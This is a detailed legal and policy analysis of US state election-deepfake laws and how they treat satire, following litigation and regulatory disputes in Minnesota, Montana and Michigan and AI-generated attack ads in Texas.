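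The plaintiffs call this vague. According to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*, their lawyers argue that terms such as "realistic" and "reasonable person" invite discriminatory enforcement. This argument goes too far as a general attack on reasonable-person tests, but it is stronger for the Harris video. California's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the video, Minnesota's officials said no reasonable person would believe it, and the Eighth Circuit thought a reasonable person could. An amateur can hardly be expected to know whether a new video is legal if government lawyers cannot agree about a famous one after months of argument.

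Guessing wrong also has worse consequences under a definition than under an exemption. A true exemption protects satire even if it fools some viewers, while the definition protects it only until the imitation becomes convincing. As voice and video generators improve, the definition will cover more jokes without any change in the law, unless judges give more weight to the words than to the voice. An exemption would also have given Franson an argument to make about her repost, since the video was just as satirical without its label.

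States have a reason to prefer the definition to an unconditional exemption, which lets someone publish a convincing fake and call it a joke after getting caught. A reasonable-viewer test avoids arguments about what counts as satire and depends on whether voters are likely to be misled, which is the harm these laws are meant to prevent. But a state that chooses this test cannot claim that it leaves satire alone, because the state will sometimes prosecute real satire, or at least frighten satirists into adding a label.

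### X Corp.'s separate suit

X Corp. filed its own challenge to Minnesota's law in April 2025. According to Fortune, the company said the law would criminalise "innocuous, election-related speech, including humor". It based its challenge on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and on Section 230, the federal law that overrode California's AB 2655. In July 2025 the court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

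That claim failed on 2 December 2025, again for lack of standing. Judge Provinzino ruled that X had not shown it ever disseminates deepfakes with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer had admitted as much. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her calling the company "agnostic" about why its users post them. The ruling suggests that the intent requirement protects a neutral platform fairly well. It protects the platform's users much less, because a person who mocks a candidate usually intends to hurt that candidate or influence the election.

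X then amended its complaint. By late September 2026, Ellison had asked a federal judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the court is holding the Kohls case for possible coordination with X's.

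Minnesota could therefore enforce its law during the 2026 campaign, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) noted after the February decision. Franson now has the clearest path to a ruling on whether the law is constitutional. The Eighth Circuit agreed that she has standing, and Colloton wrote that the trial court may still consider a permanent injunction despite her delay.

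## Montana: campaign mailers that tested a satire exemption

Montana's election deepfake law exempts satire and parody, unlike Hawaii's and Minnesota's, and does not make satirists add a label, unlike California's AB 2839. In the spring of 2026, a political committee mailed voters altered photographs of three Republican candidates, and the state received three complaints. The state's campaign regulator took nearly four months to conclude that the mailers were satire. Even after that finding, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee.

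### The mailers

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, is the treasurer of Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee. Its mailers attacked the voting records of Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for a state House seat, and of Eric Albus and Llew Jones, two state representatives running for the Senate.

The committee altered real photographs for the Carlson and Albus mailers, adding a pride flag and a button with pronouns, and accused each candidate of using taxpayers' money to push a "woke agenda", according to Drew's Daily Montanan report, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. The Jones mailer commented on his vote for a higher gas tax by showing him with a gas pump that priced fuel at an "arm" and a "leg", with money pouring out of the nozzle.

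The pride flags in the mailers referred to a vote on House Bill 9, which funds cultural grants around the state. In 2023 it funded 65 organisations, including museums, symphonies and art galleries, and the mailers singled out three of them. The bill passed the House by 95 votes to 5 and the Senate by 37 to 12. Bartel, then a senator, voted for it himself. His lawyer, Matthew Monforton, said Bartel now realised his vote was a mistake.

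Albus defended his vote for the 2025 version, partly because some of the money went to a local arts council. He told Drew that he had voted against all the "gender ideology" bills that session, and called it "rather disingenuous and very, very hypocritical" for Bartel to attack him for a vote Bartel had also cast. *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), by the committee's other lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes the flags and buttons as criticism of votes on "gender-related legislation," although the bill was an arts funding bill.

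### What Senate Bill 25 covers

Janet Ellis, a Democratic state senator from Helena, sponsored the law. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025), a deepfake is AI-generated or other synthetic media that depicts a candidate or party. Its maker must intend to injure the reputation of that candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". It must also do one of two things:

- appear to a reasonable person to show someone saying or doing something that did not happen;
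- give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression of someone's appearance, actions or speech from the one the unaltered original would give.

California's older deepfake law, AB 972, requires a video both to look authentic and to change the viewer's impression. Montana's law requires only one of these, and the second applies well to the flag mailers because the original photograph for each has no flag in it.

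The ban applies to people and organisations "working in an official election capacity", a phrase the law does not define. They may not pay for or sponsor an election communication that they knew, or should have known, was a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. An unpaid joke on a private Facebook page therefore seems to be safe. A campaign can break the law by carelessly passing on someone else's fake, because "should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is much easier to prove than the actual malice required in California or the recklessness required in Hawaii.

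Sources disagree about when the law applies. Drew and the Billings television station KTVQ, in *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), describe a window of 60 days before an election. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes 60 days before voting begins. The text supports counting from the start of voting, because it refers to 60 days "of the initiation of voting". An early draft of the Montana Legislature's *PD 0020* (2024) counted from the election itself, and a later draft switched to the start of voting. Montana begins absentee voting about a month before election day, so the change moved the start of the November 2026 window from early September to early August.

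It is less clear when the ban ends. If "within 60 days of" covers only the days before voting starts, the ban ends when voting starts and leaves the last month of the campaign unregulated, which legislators are very unlikely to have wanted. If it also covers the days after voting starts, the ban runs past election day. The ambiguity probably made no difference to the primary mailers, since Carlson dated her complaint 20 April and the primary was on 2 June.

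A campaign can avoid the ban with a disclaimer stating that AI has significantly edited the image, audio or video, and that the result "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A printed notice needs bold 12-point type, and a notice on a video must take up at least 4 per cent of the picture's height, so Montana's label would not have covered up a parody the way California's did. The required wording is a greater burden than the size rules. It is also careless, because the law covers fakes made with "other digital technology", and a campaign that altered an image with ordinary photo-editing software would have to say that AI had edited it.

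The ban and penalties do not apply to "a deepfake that constitutes satire or parody", so satire needs no disclaimer. The law does not define either word. It also exempts news broadcasts, stations paid to run an ad and online services, some with conditions.

Penalties increase each time the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator, makes a "sufficiency finding" on a complaint. The first finding can bring civil penalties. The commissioner must refer a second to the county attorney for prosecution as a misdemeanor, which carries up to six months in jail and a $500 fine. A third goes to prosecutors as a felony, with up to two years in state prison and a $5,000 fine. Bartel faced three complaints from one primary season, so findings on all three could in theory have led to a felony referral.

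Candidates can also sue. Courts must give these cases priority if the candidate shows present or continuing harm, and a candidate who wins gets an injunction and legal fees. Bartel's lawyers told the court in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) that a candidate could collect up to $10,000 without showing actual damages. They misread the bill, which allows the $10,000 in punitive damages only if the candidate has proved actual damages. But a candidate can win the injunction and fees without that proof, and those are enough to deter a small committee.

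### Could a voter mistake the mailers for real photographs?

The Jones mailer uses an AI-generated picture to illustrate the old figure of speech "an arm and a leg." It shows a gas station charging that price and banknotes coming out of the nozzle, so it is plainly not a record of a real event.

The flag mailers are a harder case. Politicians do pose with pride flags, and a voter who knew little about Albus could have thought he had attended a Pride event. Monforton and Schulman themselves describe the committee's mailers as regularly using "realistic" AI-generated and synthetic content. Bartel denied wanting anyone to think the candidates had posed that way and said the images were a comment on their votes. A careful reader could tell from the oversized buttons that the images were a joke. But many people only glance at political mailers, and there appears to be no evidence about what the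 recipients believed.

Carlson thought the deception was plain. She told Drew that altering a person's photograph to make a falsehood look true was "a form of identity theft". She added that the law allowed the committee to lie about her or alter her photograph as long as it disclosed that it had done so. Her description of the law was right for ordinary attack ads but left out the exemption for satire.

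The mailers may have misled voters about her politics, and they showed her doing something she never did. Her complaint covers both, but SB 25 addresses only the second. The law would not have applied if the committee had printed the same accusation, however unfair, beside an unaltered photograph. Representative Cochran raised a similar objection during the legislature's debate, saying that an AI deepfake is no different from a real photograph with a false story.

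One difference favours Carlson and Albus, though. Readers can recognise the words "woke agenda" as an opponent's opinion, while a photograph of Albus waving the flag looks like proof that he holds the view himself. That could seriously hurt Albus in a Republican primary, since he advertises a near-perfect rating from the Montana Family Foundation.

The flag mailers therefore arguably met the definition of a deepfake. That alone would not have decided the case against Bartel, because SB 25 exempts satirical deepfakes. For Albus, this means the law offers no remedy for a satirical fake picture, even if voters believed it.

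### Nearly four months under complaint

The complaints reached the commissioner, Chris Gallus, on 28 April and 4 May. *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (2026) explains why he accepted all three even though he later decided that they should fail. State rules give his office five days to check whether a complaint meets basic requirements, and the office tends to accept complaints so that voters without lawyers are not at a disadvantage. He also had no court rulings or earlier decisions of his own on deepfakes to guide him.

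Bartel and the committee sued on 6 May, two days after the last complaint arrived. The defendants in *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* were Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and Kevin Downs, the attorney for Lewis and Clark County. Monforton told Drew that Montana's legislators were "the biggest crybabies in the nation". Carlson found it "rich in irony" that fellow Republicans who disliked activist judges were asking one to strike down a law they might have broken.

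Gallus originally wanted Bartel's response by 8 May. He extended the deadline to 18 May at Monforton's request, and then again because the law was new and the lawsuit was pending. On 17 July the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, and on 30 July Gallus again called for a response. Bartel's lawyers replied on 10 August that the complaints were insufficient under the state's rules, and that if Gallus disagreed he should wait for the court.

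By then Knudsen's lawyers were arguing in court that the mailers fitted "squarely" within the satire exemption, while the complaints remained open. Monforton and Schulman (2026) pointed out this mismatch on 17 August in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 20 August, the day before the hearing, Gallus agreed with the state. He rejected the argument that the complaints were insufficient, but concluded that he needed no more facts to see that the mailers were satire, and said he would dismiss all three complaints.

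In a single paragraph of reasoning, he drew on the Merriam-Webster and Cambridge online dictionaries to define satire as the use of humour, wit or sarcasm to criticise or to expose wrongdoing, often in politics. He concluded that the mailers "fall squarely within these definitions" because they drew attention to voting records with "humorous or outlandish images", such as the oversized buttons and the money in the nozzle. He did not discuss the pride flags, the least outlandish part of the mailers and the part voters were most likely to believe.

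Adam Schulman of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute welcomed the result but said a citizen should not need months of proceedings and a federal lawsuit to learn that he may ridicule politicians. He also suspected that the state was trying to avoid a ruling because it expected to lose.

Bartel's side shares some responsibility for the delay. Monforton asked for the first extension, and the lawsuit was one of Gallus's reasons for the second. In the August reply, as Gallus describes it, Bartel's side argued that the complaints were insufficient. If they had sent a letter in May claiming the satire exemption, they might have had an answer sooner. In their brief of 17 August, Bartel's lawyers called it "entirely unclear" whether the mailers met the definition of satire that the state was proposing. They had a reason to keep the question open, since a clear exemption would have weakened their claim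 that the law threatened him.

Still, Gallus based his decision only on the images, which he already had in the spring. He announced it 114 days after the first complaints arrived and 11 weeks after the primary. A satirist who waited for that decision before publishing again would have missed the rest of the primary campaign. The exemption protects satirists from penalties, but it did not protect Bartel from an investigation, because the investigation could begin before anyone decided whether the mailers were satire.

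A faster procedure would help. The commissioner could rule on the exemption during the five-day check when the material makes the answer clear, or give opinions before a mailer goes out. Neither would be easy in a close case, and opponents would still have a reason to file complaints when they would do the most damage.

Other disputes are about whether an ad used AI at all. According to Monforton and Schulman, an investigator from the commissioner's office warned legislators that the office would probably need outside experts to determine this. In May the office received a complaint about a video that linked John Fitzpatrick to Barack Obama. Schreiber (2026) answered in *Schreiber HD 76 Response* that nobody had used AI to make the video's images or audio, and that the ad simply placed separate pictures of the two men together.

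### Why the promised dismissals did not end the case

U.S. District Judge Susan Watters heard the request for an injunction in Billings on 21 August. Gallus told KTVQ that the mailers lacked the disclaimer but that "it wasn't required" because they were satirical. Schulman replied that the declaration covered only the three existing complaints and "didn't speak to anything that could happen in the future".

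The state had already argued that Bartel lacked standing because his mailers were clearly exempt, so he had no reason to fear the law. Hawaii and Minnesota had made much the same argument based on the definitions in their laws. Montana's argument was stronger because its law had an express exemption. But the facts were less favorable to Montana, because Bartel's mailers had already drawn three complaints. At least two came from the candidates pictured in them, who evidently did not consider the mailers exempt.

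In her order of 16 September, Judge Watters held that the plaintiffs had standing and that Gallus's promise did not make the case moot, so the court still had a dispute to decide. *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, summarises both holdings. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Watters found the fear of enforcement legitimate because of the primary complaints and the way Gallus had handled them.

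This is the right result on these facts. Bartel wanted to send new mailers before the November election, and Gallus had not promised to reject complaints about those. One planned mailer criticised another legislator, Senator Dunwell, for voting to raise the gas tax. Even a broader promise from Gallus would not have stopped a candidate from going directly to a state court, where a judge would decide what counts as satire.

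Federal courts are also wary of defendants who change course shortly before a ruling, since they could change back once the case is over. Gallus may well have been sincere. His explanation for accepting the complaints is reasonable, but it implies that he would accept the next ones too, putting Bartel through the same process again.

### Why a law with a satire exemption probably still fails

Judge Watters also found that the law restricts speech by both content and viewpoint and that it probably fails strict scrutiny. She accepted that Montana has a compelling interest in protecting elections, but not that SB 25 is narrow enough. Judges in California and Hawaii had reached the same conclusion about their states' laws, neither of which had a usable exemption for satire.

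The satire exemption narrowed the law but could not cure these defects, which lie in the restrictions on speech that isn't satire. An attack ad with an altered photograph is still political speech even if it isn't satirical, and the First Amendment also protects a good deal of false political speech.

The finding on viewpoint comes from the definition. Monforton and Schulman argued that SB 25 restricts images meant to harm a candidate's reputation but permits those meant to improve it. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a commentary for the conservative site PJ Media, likewise objects in its headline that the state "wrote criticism into the offense".

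The definition also covers a flattering fake if its maker means to "deceive a voter", so a candidate who invents a photograph of himself rescuing flood victims could break the law. But a critical fake is covered if its maker intends only to injure, even without intent to deceive. That difference is probably enough for a finding of viewpoint discrimination, and the state did little to contest one. According to the plaintiffs, Knudsen did not dispute that the law was based on content and viewpoint.

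Legislators could fix this part by deleting the words about reputation and keeping those about intent to deceive. That would also help satirists, since Bartel could then argue that he meant to mock Carlson, not to fool anyone. But the law would still regulate speech by its content, so the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

Montana's own arguments somewhat weakened its case on that test. Knudsen's lawyers defended the definition against the charge of vagueness by saying that "in the vast majority of cases" reasonable people will be able to tell whether something is a deepfake. Bartel's lawyers answered that, if so, a candidate can deal with a fake simply by pointing it out. The legislative record was also thin. Courts want evidence of a problem before they let a state restrict political speech, although a legislature does not have to wait for a disaster. Ellis told a committee in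 January 2025 that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana", and that people wanted to regulate deepfakes because they knew they were coming.

Some of the plaintiffs' alternatives to SB 25 were weak. The plaintiffs cited a Montana law against interfering with voters by force, threats or undue influence, and noted that New Hampshire had charged the man behind the fake Biden robocalls with voter suppression. Such laws may cover a fake message that tells people not to vote, but they would not cover a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, which is closer to what SB 25 was meant to address.

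The plaintiffs also overstated the law's reach when they called it "even more sweeping" than California's and Hawaii's. It does require less proof of fault and, unlike California's, carries criminal penalties. But it covers only paid or sponsored communications, requires a much smaller label than California did, and exempts satire outright.

Their objection to the label's wording is more persuasive. The state compared the disclaimer to the campaign finance disclosures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Those disclosures identify who paid for an ad, whereas Montana's notice describes the ad itself. If Bartel put the notice on the Dunwell mailer, the mailer would state that the senator had voted for a higher gas tax and also that it showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". A reader could easily conclude that the claim about the vote was false. A label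 reading "This image has been altered" would have warned voters about the picture without casting doubt on the facts beside it.

Bartel's lawyers argued that an undefined exemption for satire "simply exchanges" some overbreadth for more vagueness, a phrase borrowed from a 1980 California case. Montana gave that argument some support by using two sets of definitions in one month. The state's lawyers used definitions from copyright law, which are based on comic effect and ridicule, while Gallus used dictionary definitions.

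Gallus's definition is broad enough to cover almost any sarcastic attack ad. A campaign could put a realistic fake of its opponent beside a mocking slogan and claim the exemption, so the law would restrict very little. A narrower definition would let the law restrict more ads but would again leave people like Bartel unsure what the exemption covers. Montana's legislators left the words undefined, which left that choice to the commissioner.

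### Whom the order protects

The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Judge Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision limiting injunctions that reach beyond the people who sued. Bartel's lawyers had argued, citing a Ninth Circuit ruling from earlier in 2026, that a content-based law that fails strict scrutiny cannot be enforced against anyone. A judge can think a whole law is probably invalid and still have power to help only the parties before her.

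The ruling is also preliminary. Watters found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but a final judgment could still go the other way. The headline of Hansen's Daily Montanan report, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, slightly overstates the ruling. MediaPost's headline, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), is accurate.

Bartel could send his general election mailers without the state's disclaimer. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, told viewers to expect more AI in campaign ads in the following weeks. But SB 25 still applied to other committees, so any that took the order as permission risked a complaint and the process that Bartel went through. Bartel's own protection may also be incomplete, because the order restrains the officials he sued but does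 not formally bind a candidate who sues him in state court.

It is unclear whether Montana appealed the order. The state had 30 days to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which already has California's appeal over AB 2655.

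## Michigan: many joke videos and one lawsuit

Michigan's legislators passed two election deepfake laws in 2023 because they worried about convincing fakes. By the summer of 2026, campaigns in the state were mostly using AI for jokes. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, a July 2026 story for the Michigan Public Radio Network, Jackson interviewed Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative and co-sponsor of the legislation. Tsernoglou had feared that fakes would trick voters into thinking a candidate had said or done something they hadn't, but she said legislators "didn't exactly know how the technology would evolve". Jackson reported only one use of the legislation, a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate over a false portrayal.

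### Who made the videos

The candidate on the tractor was Aric Nesbitt, a state senator seeking the Republican nomination for governor. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026), an article on the news site Bridge Michigan, describes his June ad. An AI-generated Nesbitt drives towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, who has fallen to the ground, and the ad includes the line "Justice is coming". In June alone, his campaign released three fully AI-generated ads against Jocelyn Benson, the Democratic front-runner to succeed Whitmer. In one, the Statue of Liberty comes to life and appears to crush two other Democrats. In another, Nesbitt crashes a tractor through what looks like a Benson fundraiser and then a seven-layer cake.

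Nesbitt left the race later that month, after Donald Trump endorsed his rival John James. Another Republican candidate, the businessman Perry Johnson, published a six-minute AI ad in which he chases James to make him debate. Johnson tackles James on a golf course and pulls off his face, which is a mask worn by Benson.

*Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (Axios, 2026) identifies the muscular Senate candidate as Mike Rogers, a Republican, but does not say who made the image. It is also unclear who made two other videos. In one, Whitmer marvels that eight years have passed, and Gavin Newsom replies that time flies "when you're getting rich off the taxpayers". This may come from a Nesbitt ad, since Axios reports that he used the likenesses of Whitmer and others, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. In the other, Republican candidates and insiders make puns on the name of Mike Cox, a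 former state attorney general who was also running for governor.

At least one Michigan video was strange but more believable than a living Statue of Liberty. FOX 2 Detroit's *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online* is about an AI-generated clip of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, setting a chair on fire. Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for attorney general, posted it.

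### A labelling rule and a ban

The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires anyone who creates or first publishes a paid political ad made wholly or substantially with AI to disclose that. On a video with sound, the notice must appear for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other text, and a voice must also read it at the beginning or end. This labelling rule applies even to ads that aren't deceptive, so an AI-made picture of a sunrise needs the notice. Satire and parody are exempt, but the rule defines neither.

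The ban is in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* and applies to unpaid posts as well as ads. It has no satire exemption. It covers only AI-made media that a reasonable viewer would wrongly believe, and a person breaks it only if all of these conditions are met:

- the person knows that the media falsely represents someone;
- the person distributes it within 90 days before an election;
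- the person intends it to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, and it is reasonably likely to do so;
- the person intends to change votes by deceiving people into believing the fake, and this too is reasonably likely.

Michigan held its primary on 4 August and its general election on 3 November, so the two 90-day windows ran back to back from 6 May until the general election. The ban does not apply to media with a disclaimer, but a video must show the disclaimer throughout. A first violation can bring 90 days in jail and a $500 fine, and a second within five years of a conviction is a felony with up to five years in prison.

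The last condition on the list gives satirists much of the protection that an exemption would. In Minnesota, intent to influence the election is enough, but a Michigan prosecutor would have to show that the distributor meant to fool people. Mary Franson, the Minnesota legislator who shared the Kamala Harris parody without its label, would have had a good defence in Michigan if she shared it as a joke. But a satirist might still have to argue that at trial. The Michigan law also requires intent to harm a candidate, so it doesn't cover flattering fakes. Judges in California and Montana objected to similar wording as viewpoint discrimination.

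Michigan also bars anyone suing under the ban from seeking a preliminary injunction. This prevents a candidate from getting a joke taken down before a court has examined it properly, but it also makes it unlikely that the victim of a real deception will get an order before the vote.

### Nesbitt's tractor under the two laws

Nesbitt's ad about Whitmer ends with an AI imitation of Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, saying that "Michigan law requires me to tell you" about the use of AI. The law probably didn't require this disclosure. The labelling rule applies only to paid ads and exempts satire, and showing a politician on a tractor bearing down on the governor is a fairly clear case of ridicule by exaggeration. The ban did not apply either, because no reasonable viewer would think the ad was a recording of an attempt to run Whitmer over.

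The campaign may have added the notice for safety, since the law does not define the exemption and the notice takes only a few seconds to say. State advice could encourage that caution. The Michigan Attorney General's voter guide, *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, describes a 2023 law that requires politicians and campaigns to disclose AI in ads or risk fines or jail. The guide does not mention satire, and it treats the disclosure law and the ban as one law, although only the ban carries jail time. It also advises voters to check who posted any video of Nessel talking about the election.

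Nesbitt's campaign turned its disclaimer into another joke by giving the line to Michigan's chief law enforcement officer, although Judge Mendez, in California, had thought a mandatory disclaimer would ruin the joke. The campaign could do this because Michigan's labelling rule doesn't affect most of the video. The constant on-screen notice required to avoid the ban would have been harder to work into the script.

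The complaint that followed, like the one about the tomatoes thrown at Karen Bass, was about violence rather than deception, so the label did not address it. Tsernoglou told Hermani that legislators had not considered AI ads that incite political violence, and that she would want to take a second look at the law. Nesbitt responded in a statement published by News From The States that "the only thing getting run over here is the Whitmer legacy". States can already punish incitement, and a cartoonish tractor chase is very unlikely to qualify.

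### Jason Tunney's lawsuit

Jackson's description of the unnamed candidate who sued fits Jason Tunney, a Saginaw lawyer and conservative Republican. Before a special state Senate primary on 3 February 2026, a website and a Facebook page carried AI videos that falsely presented him as gay, including one that showed him kissing another man. According to Michigan News Source, the videos had no labels, and the material also claimed he had the support of a transgender group whose name was a pun on his own. Tunney, who is married to a woman, called the videos "an unlawful and deceptive attempt to influence" the primary. His three Republican opponents denied any part in them.

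These videos were much closer to what the legislators had feared, because they appeared inside the 90-day window, showed ordinary behaviour, and could have been believed by a voter who did not know Tunney. The person responsible could cite the pun as evidence of ridicule. Montana's regulator accepted the pride-flag mailers as satire, but Michigan's ban has no satire exemption, so a court would have to decide whether viewers would believe the videos and whether the distributor meant them to.

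Tunney asked a judge to order a "controversial right-wing personality" to pay him $150,000, according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. There appears to be no published account of the defence or the outcome. Michigan's deepfake law lets a private plaintiff seek only a permanent injunction and legal fees, so his claim for damages probably rests on defamation or another older kind of lawsuit. If so, the deepfake law may play little part in the only case known to have used it.

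Tunney said the state police were investigating, while Nessel's office said it was not investigating at the time. No charges seem to have followed. He evidently won the nomination despite the videos, since MLive reported him running for the seat in May. There is no sign of another lawsuit under the ban before the November election.

### A complaint about a folder

By July the labelling rule had led to one complaint, over an attack ad in a congressional race. Michigan Values PAC had spent $365,000 on cable ads calling the Democrat Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine, "Donald Trump's handpicked ambassador". The ad appears to show Trump with a folder that has footage of her on it. One of her supporters complained that AI had made this image and that the ad did not disclose this.

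The PAC denied using AI. Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that its journalists ran the ad through two detection tools. One rated it as probably human-made, and the other found no strong signs of AI. Such tools make mistakes, so these results do not settle whether the PAC used AI.

The rule also may not cover the race. The Michigan Department of State was not applying it to federal candidates, because the Campaign Finance Act's general definition of a candidate excludes them. But the rule refers to ads about candidates for "federal, state, or local office", and the department was still reviewing whether it could apply to other spending on federal races. Elias Law Group, a law firm, says federal campaign law may override Michigan's requirements in federal races. The same doubt applies to the Rogers picture, which the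 ban would not cover anyway if its maker meant to flatter him.

### The case for rules that ignore the tool

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Jackson that a rule against deceptive content should not depend on whether its maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor. The Brink dispute illustrates his point. Brink's supporter had to allege AI because Michigan's rule requires no label on a composite made with ordinary editing software, even though voters would see the same folder either way.

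Neither of Michigan's deepfake laws applies to real footage used in a misleading context. In the Democratic Senate primary, ads reused an old clip of Barack Obama that could look like a new endorsement of Haley Stevens. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Detroit council member called the ads "deceptive" and that Stevens had never claimed Obama endorsed her Senate campaign.

Some older laws already work the way Brennen recommends. The Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025) announced a year's probation for two men who organised robocalls to discourage Black voters in Detroit. The prosecution did not need an AI law, but it was very slow. The calls went out before the 2020 election, and the men were sentenced in December 2025.

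A general rule against deception would be fairer than Michigan's present ban, which lets a campaign fool voters as long as it doesn't use AI. It would also restrict far more political speech. If it covered the Obama clip, it would resemble the state laws against false campaign statements that courts struck down between 2014 and 2016. A court has already faulted Hawaii's law for its undefined term "digital technology", which went beyond AI. A legislature could write a narrow rule against lies about when and how to vote, which Judge Mendez thought more defensible, but that rule would not have helped Tunney. Defamation law might, and it has always applied regardless of the tool used.

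### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

Ilana Beller works on AI policy at Public Citizen, which helped write Michigan's laws. She worries that voters will get used to AI material and that politicians caught doing something wrong will dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage liars gain this way the "liar's dividend". Cliff Lampe, a professor at the University of Michigan, described the same danger to WJR, a Detroit radio station.

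A dispute in Michigan's 11th Congressional District shows how hard it can be to tell an excuse from a truthful denial. In an audio clip online by November 2025, a voice identified as Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator, says the "entire purpose" of his campaign is to preserve American support for Israel. Aisha Farooqi, who was running against him in the primary, reposted the clip on 21 July, and an advocacy group's later post drew more than 1.5 million views. Moss said someone had either spliced the clip together or fabricated it. Farooqi replied that a simple audio analysis would confirm it was his voice. NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* does not establish who was right. Moss won the primary by more than 26,000 votes.

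Michigan's ban would be of limited use to Moss even if the clip is fake. Someone who shares a fake believing it is real does not break the law, and the ban does not cover real recordings spliced together by hand, because they involve no AI. If the clip is genuine, neither law penalises a false denial, and a law that did would have to overcome the Supreme Court's protection of false statements in *Alvarez*.

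### Whether the law prevented anything worse

Matthew Bierlein, the Republican state representative who co-sponsored the legislation, credits it with keeping videos like the one about Cox harmless. He told Jackson that the makers could easily have shown realistic versions of the same people saying "serious but damning" things. Nesbitt's labels show that at least one campaign paid attention to the rules. Elias Law Group advises considering terms about AI in contracts with media vendors, which is another way the law could change behaviour without a prosecution.

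But filmmakers made the same kind of comedy in Los Angeles, including the Batman video, under different rules. Campaigns may have preferred jokes anyway, because jokes attract viewers and are less likely to cause a backlash than a fraud that journalists expose. Tunney's case also shows that the ban did not deter everyone. Brennen doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference, partly because research suggests that voters seldom notice disclaimers and that political ads seldom change minds. If he is right about the ads, a deceptive deepfake may also be less likely to swing an election than Beller fears.

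One lawsuit and one complaint are too little evidence to decide between these views. To test Bierlein's view, researchers could count realistic, unlabelled fakes in similar races in Michigan and in the 20 or so states without such laws, before and after Michigan's law took effect. Evidence that a campaign had abandoned a convincing fake on a lawyer's advice would support his view more directly. To test Brennen's view, researchers could run an experiment showing voters the same false scene made with AI, with editing software and with an actor. If the AI version fools no more people than the others, a special rule for AI is hard to justify, unless AI makes such fakes so cheap to produce that voters see many more of them.

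Beller's concern could be valid whichever of the two men is right. Testing it would require a record of each time a politician called a recording fake, a forensic examination of each recording, and surveys of whether voters believed the denials.

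## Texas and Kentucky: realistic attack ads that could also be called satire

Three 2026 ads from Texas and Kentucky are harder to recognize as fake than the Michigan ad in which the Statue of Liberty came to life, because they show politicians doing things politicians really do: dancing, talking to a camera and checking into a hotel. Each ad attacked a candidate for Congress and carried a notice in small type, and two of the notices called the ad satire. Nobody appears to have filed a formal complaint or lawsuit over any of the three, so no judge or regulator has said whether those two ads were satire.

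### Cornyn and Crockett on the dance floor

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was challenging the incumbent, John Cornyn, for the Republican nomination for the US Senate. In mid-January, Paxton's campaign released an ad that shows Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Dallas who was running for the same seat. The Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn* describes the pair two-stepping in cowboy boots in a honky-tonk, swing-dancing in the Senate and waltzing in front of the Capitol.

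Cornyn and Crockett never danced together, but the idea came from Cornyn, who told a reporter in 2024 that it is hard to pass a bill without "a dance partner" and that he had offered to be Crockett's. The ad also uses real clips of Crockett describing their good working relationship. Paxton's post accused Cornyn of "selling us out every step of the way". Paxton's campaign gave no further defence to The Texas Tribune (2026), which reviewed the AI ads in the primary.

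The disclaimer appeared at the very end, in tiny white letters. It described "certain video" as AI "satire that does not represent real events", according to Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. Texas did not require a disclaimer. A bill by Dade Phelan, a former speaker of the Texas House, would have required one on political ads that use AI. It passed the House in 2025 but died in the Senate without reaching a committee.

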